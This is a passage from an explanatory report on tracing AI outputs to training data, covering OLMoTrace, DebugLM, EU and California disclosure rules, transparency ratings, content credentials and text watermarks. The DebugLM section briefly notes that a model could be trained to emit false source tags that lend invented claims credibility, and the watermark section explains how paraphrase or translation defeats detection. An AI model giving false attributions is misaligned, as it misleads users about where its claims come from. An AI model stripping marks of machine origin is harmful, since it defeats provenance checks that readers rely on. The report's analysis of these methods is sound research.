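*GUDA* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a group of images by making the model forget it, then checks the estimates against models trained without that group. On CIFAR-10, this worked better than adding up scores for single images. A second test repeats the procedure for artistic styles, which are closer to what artists ask about, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open generator.

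These collections are still small. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), which introduced MUCS, acknowledges that its test is far from the scale of the data behind today's large generators. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) applied a fast method to Stable Diffusion and its hundreds of millions of training images. They could not feasibly retrain the model repeatedly, so they checked only whether the fast method reproduced the rankings of a slower one. This check cannot detect errors that the two methods share.

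### From small models to large ones

The largest collection in CATT's main experiments has about 630,000 tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens is about 16 million times as large. CATT's models were also trained on the invented documents after all their other training, and they answered with a single token. This fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models that the researchers checked.

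Recall figures from such models are therefore weak evidence about recall in a commercial chatbot. The factor of 1 − p, however, follows from algebra and holds for a model of any size. It should matter most for text that appears very often in a large model's training data, such as a party slogan.

The problems with repetition and long training runs are likely to get worse with scale, because the web repeats popular claims far more than 50 times and a long pretraining run has hundreds of thousands of steps. The FakeWiki results are slight evidence against this, since the trained ranking model gained most over text search on the larger models, but those had only eight billion parameters.

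Computing time is less of an obstacle for a developer than for anyone else. In CATT, the calculation that included EK-FAC took about 7.7 hours per 1,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that rate, processing the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX would take about 166 years on one processor, or six days on 10,000. A larger model would take much longer, but leading developers have hardware on that scale.

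A developer could also answer part of the question of scale by planting invented documents in a real pretraining run, varying how early and how often each one appears, and testing which ones each method finds. This would still test only facts with short answers. To test slant, the developer would have to plant articles that differ only in emphasis and train a second model without them, much as the researchers who studied scripted Chinese news did with Llama 2.

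## Searchable training data, developers' disclosures and labels on outputs

An investigator who has a model's training data can also search it for the wording of an answer, which takes far less computation than estimating influence. Few developers let outsiders do this, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes all the training data of its OLMo models and runs a free search tool called OLMoTrace. For most commercial models, the public has at best a short description of the data, which the EU and California now require, and sometimes a label showing that a machine made the output.

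### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) highlights passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining through post-training.

Reading all of this for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 sorts it in advance. The index treats each position in the text as the start of a sequence that runs to the end, and puts these sequences in alphabetical order. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

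1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Each section of Ai2's index takes about 40 halvings. If the answer contains "the cat slept", that phrase would belong between lines 5 and 6. It shares "the cat" with line 5 and only "the" with line 6, so the longest match is "the cat". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given point in the answer.

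OLMoTrace then works through five steps:

1. Look up the longest match from every token of the answer, and drop any match that lies inside a longer one. A match cannot cross from one sentence into the next.
2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The software multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest results. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer.
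3. Fetch up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the word search from the previous section, using the question and the answer together as the search terms.

The second step favours rare words over long phrases. Multiplying the frequencies of four tokens that each make up 1% of the data gives one in 100 million. Two tokens that each occur once in 100,000 give one in 10 billion, so the shorter match ranks higher.

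The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations from inside Ai2, in which answers averaged 458 tokens. They ran on a computer with 40 terabytes of fast disk storage and no graphics processors.

To evaluate the ranking, Liu and colleagues had an expert rate, from 0 to 3, how well the top five documents matched the subject of each conversation. They then tuned the tool with ratings from GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's. In the final version, the top document scored 1.82 on average, and 63% of top documents were on the right topic. These results come from the same 98 conversations the team used for tuning, so the tool may do slightly worse on others. The ratings measure only whether a document is about the same subject as the answer.

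### Why a match does not show dependence

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the words and found ten documents that contain them. A user can open one, read the surrounding text and usually follow a link to the original web page, which helps them judge whether to believe the claim.

The match proves that these words were in the training data, but not that OLMo got the fact from those ten documents, because many other pages presumably state it in different words. If Ai2 deleted all ten and trained the model again, the answer might well be the same. In another example, OLMo wrote out a calculation with the result 210 for a competition math problem, and the same line appears in its post-training data. A model that has learned to do such calculations could have written the line without seeing it.

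Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer, or even as support for it, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that documents with matching text are likely to be influential. The retraining test on FTRACE-TREx gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since deleting the examples that stated a set of facts did much less harm than deleting those that the best gradient-based method chose.

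Exact matching also misses influence that doesn't reproduce the wording of the training text. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its answers shifted somewhat in English too, but an English answer shares no wording with a Chinese article. OLMoTrace would find nothing, or would find English pages that did not contribute to the shift. It would also miss a paraphrase or a favourable tone.

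The limit of ten documents can also hide the origin of an official slogan. If a slogan had spread through OLMo's data as widely as state media's wording had through CulturaX, ten random matches would include only about one from a known government or news site, and the user might conclude that the phrase was in ordinary use. A count of all matches, grouped by website and date, would be more informative.

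### Training a model to name its datasets

In *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model itself identifies the dataset behind a response. Khalifa and colleagues had done something similar with single documents. Mo and colleagues chose datasets because developers usually remove or reweight data one dataset at a time.

Each dataset gets a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and response, and the other has a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the response. The training loss combines the two:

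L = L(response) + β × L(response and tag, given the marker)

where β sets how much weight the tagged form gets. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets a response followed by a tag, and everyone else gets an ordinary response. With a further kind of training example, the developer can also name a tag in the prompt and make the model refuse questions related to that dataset.

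The team trained two models of 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. On new questions, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time. But a separate model with only a billion parameters, trained to sort responses by dataset, scored 98.0% and 98.6%. It had no access to the larger models' internal workings, so a high score is possible without any information about how a response was produced. The five datasets cover such different subjects that a person could probably sort most of the responses too.

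Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than recognise style. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, so that each response was a single letter. Methods that compare the text of responses largely failed, while DebugLM still usually gave the right tag. This rules out reliance on the response's style, but the model is also given the question, whose subject may be enough to identify the dataset.

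A test with questions that draw on two sources supports the same conclusion. The team generated ten tagged responses to each question and counted a success if both expected tags appeared at least once. The success rates were 99.6% and 99.8%, but the models answered only 30.1% and 21.3% of the questions correctly, so they must often have named the expected sources while giving an answer those sources did not contain. The measure also does not penalize naming extra sources.

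DebugLM learns its tags from where each training example was stored, whereas CREDIT, which trains models to report what influenced them, takes its labels from a removal test. To find out whether DebugLM's responses depend on the datasets named in their tags, a developer would have to retrain the model without one dataset and check whether the responses tagged with that dataset change.

The method also works only if the developer adds tags during training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they point out that someone could train a model to give false tags that make invented claims look credible. Its usefulness for tracing slant would depend heavily on how finely the developer divided the data, since a tag that meant "Common Crawl" would give almost no information.

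### What the EU and California require

OLMoTrace and DebugLM do not help outsiders when the developer keeps the training data private. Two laws require developers to describe that data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models, using a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026, and the twelve topics that a developer's description must cover are listed in *Civil Code section 3111*.

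| | EU form | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and of the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content | "The sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Licensed and private data | Whether the developer used any, with the names of private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
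| Data generated by AI | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The ranges are so broad that the middle one for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens. Neither law requires a list of individual works or the exact mix of sources. The EU form also leaves out pages that a chatbot fetches when it answers, although the European Commission acknowledges that these pages may significantly influence the output and invites developers to disclose them.

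The European Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest whether they trained on content from a particular website, if asked. A researcher with a list of the Pravda network's domains would find this more useful than the summary, but answering is voluntary, and the recommendation is mainly meant to help copyright holders.

### What developers have published

The EU could not enforce the duty for the first year, and several large developers ignored it. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days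 earlier. Three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It confirms that OpenAI trained on conversations with users of its products and on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of website instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The form's instructions call for actual names, but they also describe the list as a narrative summary, so OpenAI could argue that its answer complies.

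These details help a little with tracing slant. DFRLab found tens of thousands of Pravda articles in Common Crawl, and OpenAI has now confirmed that it uses text from Common Crawl. But the summary doesn't show which months OpenAI used or which pages passed its filters. Training on older models' output also makes slant harder to trace, because a slant in GPT-5.5's writing could pass to GPT-6 Astra through text that never appeared on the web. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk for models that train on other models' output in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on data provenance.

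OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs and names no dataset. It dates the start of data collection to about 2018, while the EU summary gives March 2013 for crawled pages. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so the earlier date probably covers pages that others had archived. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were both general, and the law firm Goodwin, in its briefing *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expects many smaller developers to model theirs on them.

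### Independent ratings

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin looks for the EU summaries and grades them on transparency (how clear and complete a summary is) and usefulness (how well it helps people act on their rights). By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and AIAL had graded 64 of them.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
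|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small European developers, several of which build open models. The leading commercial models mostly got Cs and Ds. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a detailed summary is possible, but they have less to lose from publishing one. AIAL also found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one, including Claude Opus 4.6, Sora 2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls this list preliminary, and some developers may have intended one summary to cover several models.

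*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics including data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and the team found cases where a company had stopped publishing something it used to disclose. The scores predate most of the EU summaries, so they can't show whether the new laws have helped.

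The two ratings can differ for the same company. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet AIAL found no EU summary for four of IBM's Granite models. IBM may well publish the information elsewhere, but someone looking for the standard form wouldn't find it.

### Trade secrets and the case for disclosure

xAI has given the fullest public defence of secrecy, in a lawsuit against California. It argues that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it builds its models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. It also argues that the law is too vague, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California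 force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a judge refused in March to block the law, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by the end of the month. The law remains in force meanwhile.

The argument has some force, because rivals could learn from a detailed list of sources, especially about which data is worth buying. It is a weak defence of pages like OpenAI's in California, which would hardly help a competitor. Developers are less likely to state another reason for secrecy, which is that the owners of listed works could sue them. Anthropic settled one copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion.

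Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue for disclosure from the perspective of writers and users. Writers who don't know their work has been used can't object or ask for payment. Users can't tell whether an answer is trustworthy or whether it copies someone's text, even though the terms of service often make them responsible for any infringement. The AI industry also has a long-term interest in disclosure, because writers who get neither money nor credit may stop producing the new material that models need.

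Wührl and colleagues do not think one method of attribution can serve everyone. A novelist may want payment, while an academic may care more about citations. Their framework therefore has three steps:

1. Identify who has a stake in a particular use, such as fact-checking. The possible parties are creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users.
2. Have them negotiate what attribution should achieve.
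3. Specify what needs a source (a claim or a character, for example), how to determine the source, and in what order to display several sources.

In the third step, the parties choose between three criteria. A source may count because it resembles the output, which is the criterion OLMoTrace applies, because it causally influenced the model, which influence functions estimate, or because the developer used it, which the EU summaries partly document. A newspaper paid for resemblance could earn money from answers that its articles never affected, while one paid for influence could go unpaid when a model copies a fact that many others had also reported.

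The framework explains what people want better than how they would get it. Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies and large publishers have far more power than individual writers or users. Users are the largest group but the hardest to organise, and slanted answers mislead them. This may be a reason to require disclosure of at least the basic facts about training data by law instead of leaving it to negotiation. The judge in the xAI case took a similar view of the public's interest, reasoning that the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

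Without publishing its training data, a developer could let approved researchers search it with a tool like OLMoTrace and return only the number of matches and the websites they came from. This would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the data, and would answer many of the questions about state media that Waight and colleagues could study only indirectly.

### Content credentials

Labels on outputs record a different part of an item's history. The best-known standard for them, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), defines content credentials, which are signed records stored with a picture, video or other file. C2PA's members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

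A credential can list the tool that made a picture, the date, later edits and any other pictures that went into it. It also contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if the file does. The tool's maker signs the credential with a secret key. To check it, a viewer's software verifies the signature against the maker's public certificate, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. If both checks succeed, nobody has altered the picture since it was signed, but this does not show that the picture represents anything fairly.

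People often lose the record by accident. A screenshot creates a new file with no credential, and many websites and messaging apps discard the credential when they shrink or convert a picture. Anyone who wants to hide a picture's origin can also delete the record. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a picture is a photograph. Some tools add an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the record in an online database, so software can recover it.

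Suppose the travel website shows a generated picture of brown water running from a tap in Lisbon. The picture's credential might identify the image generator and show that someone later cropped the picture. If the website's staff had uploaded a photograph of a kitchen as a starting point, the credential might list that too, which would be evidence of one input. But it would not normally identify the training images that influenced the picture. The generator's maker would need to know which images those were before it could record them, and data attribution methods cannot yet determine this at such a scale.

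### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it consists of tiny changes to many pixels that people can't see but software can detect. It usually survives resizing and moderate compression, though a determined person can often remove it.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the software changes how the model picks its words. In one well-known scheme, a secret key and the previous token determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Someone without the key writes green tokens about half the time. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and calculates how far the count is from chance:

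z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same but z is 1.8, and about one ordinary text in 17 would score at least as high. Short answers are therefore hard to identify, and answers with little choice of words are too, because the software can't replace "Berlin" when the user asks for the capital of Germany.

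Rewriting weakens the signal. If someone paraphrases the 200-token text so that only 40% of its word pairs survive, it should contain about 116 green tokens, and around one ordinary text in 70 would reach that number. Translation usually removes the signal. People who run an open model on their own computers can also switch the watermark off.

A text watermark normally shows only that a certain company's software produced the text. It would be the same whether the answer relied on the water company's page or the filter seller's. Researchers have also put hidden marks into training data so the owner can later test whether a model learned from it. These marks do concern an input, but as Mo and colleagues note, they show only whether the data was in the training set.

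### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect its artificial origin. These transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The act doesn't prescribe content credentials or any other single technique, but its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints as possibilities. King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) reported that official guidelines and a code of practice were still being prepared at the end of 2025. An early draft of the code called for combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because the watermark often survives a screenshot, which destroys the metadata.

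The rules also require organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Organisations that publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A website could therefore publish a generated article about immigration without a visible label if an editor had approved it. Even with a label, readers would learn only that a machine wrote the article, because the AI Act doesn't require the website to say which pages, instructions or training data shaped it.
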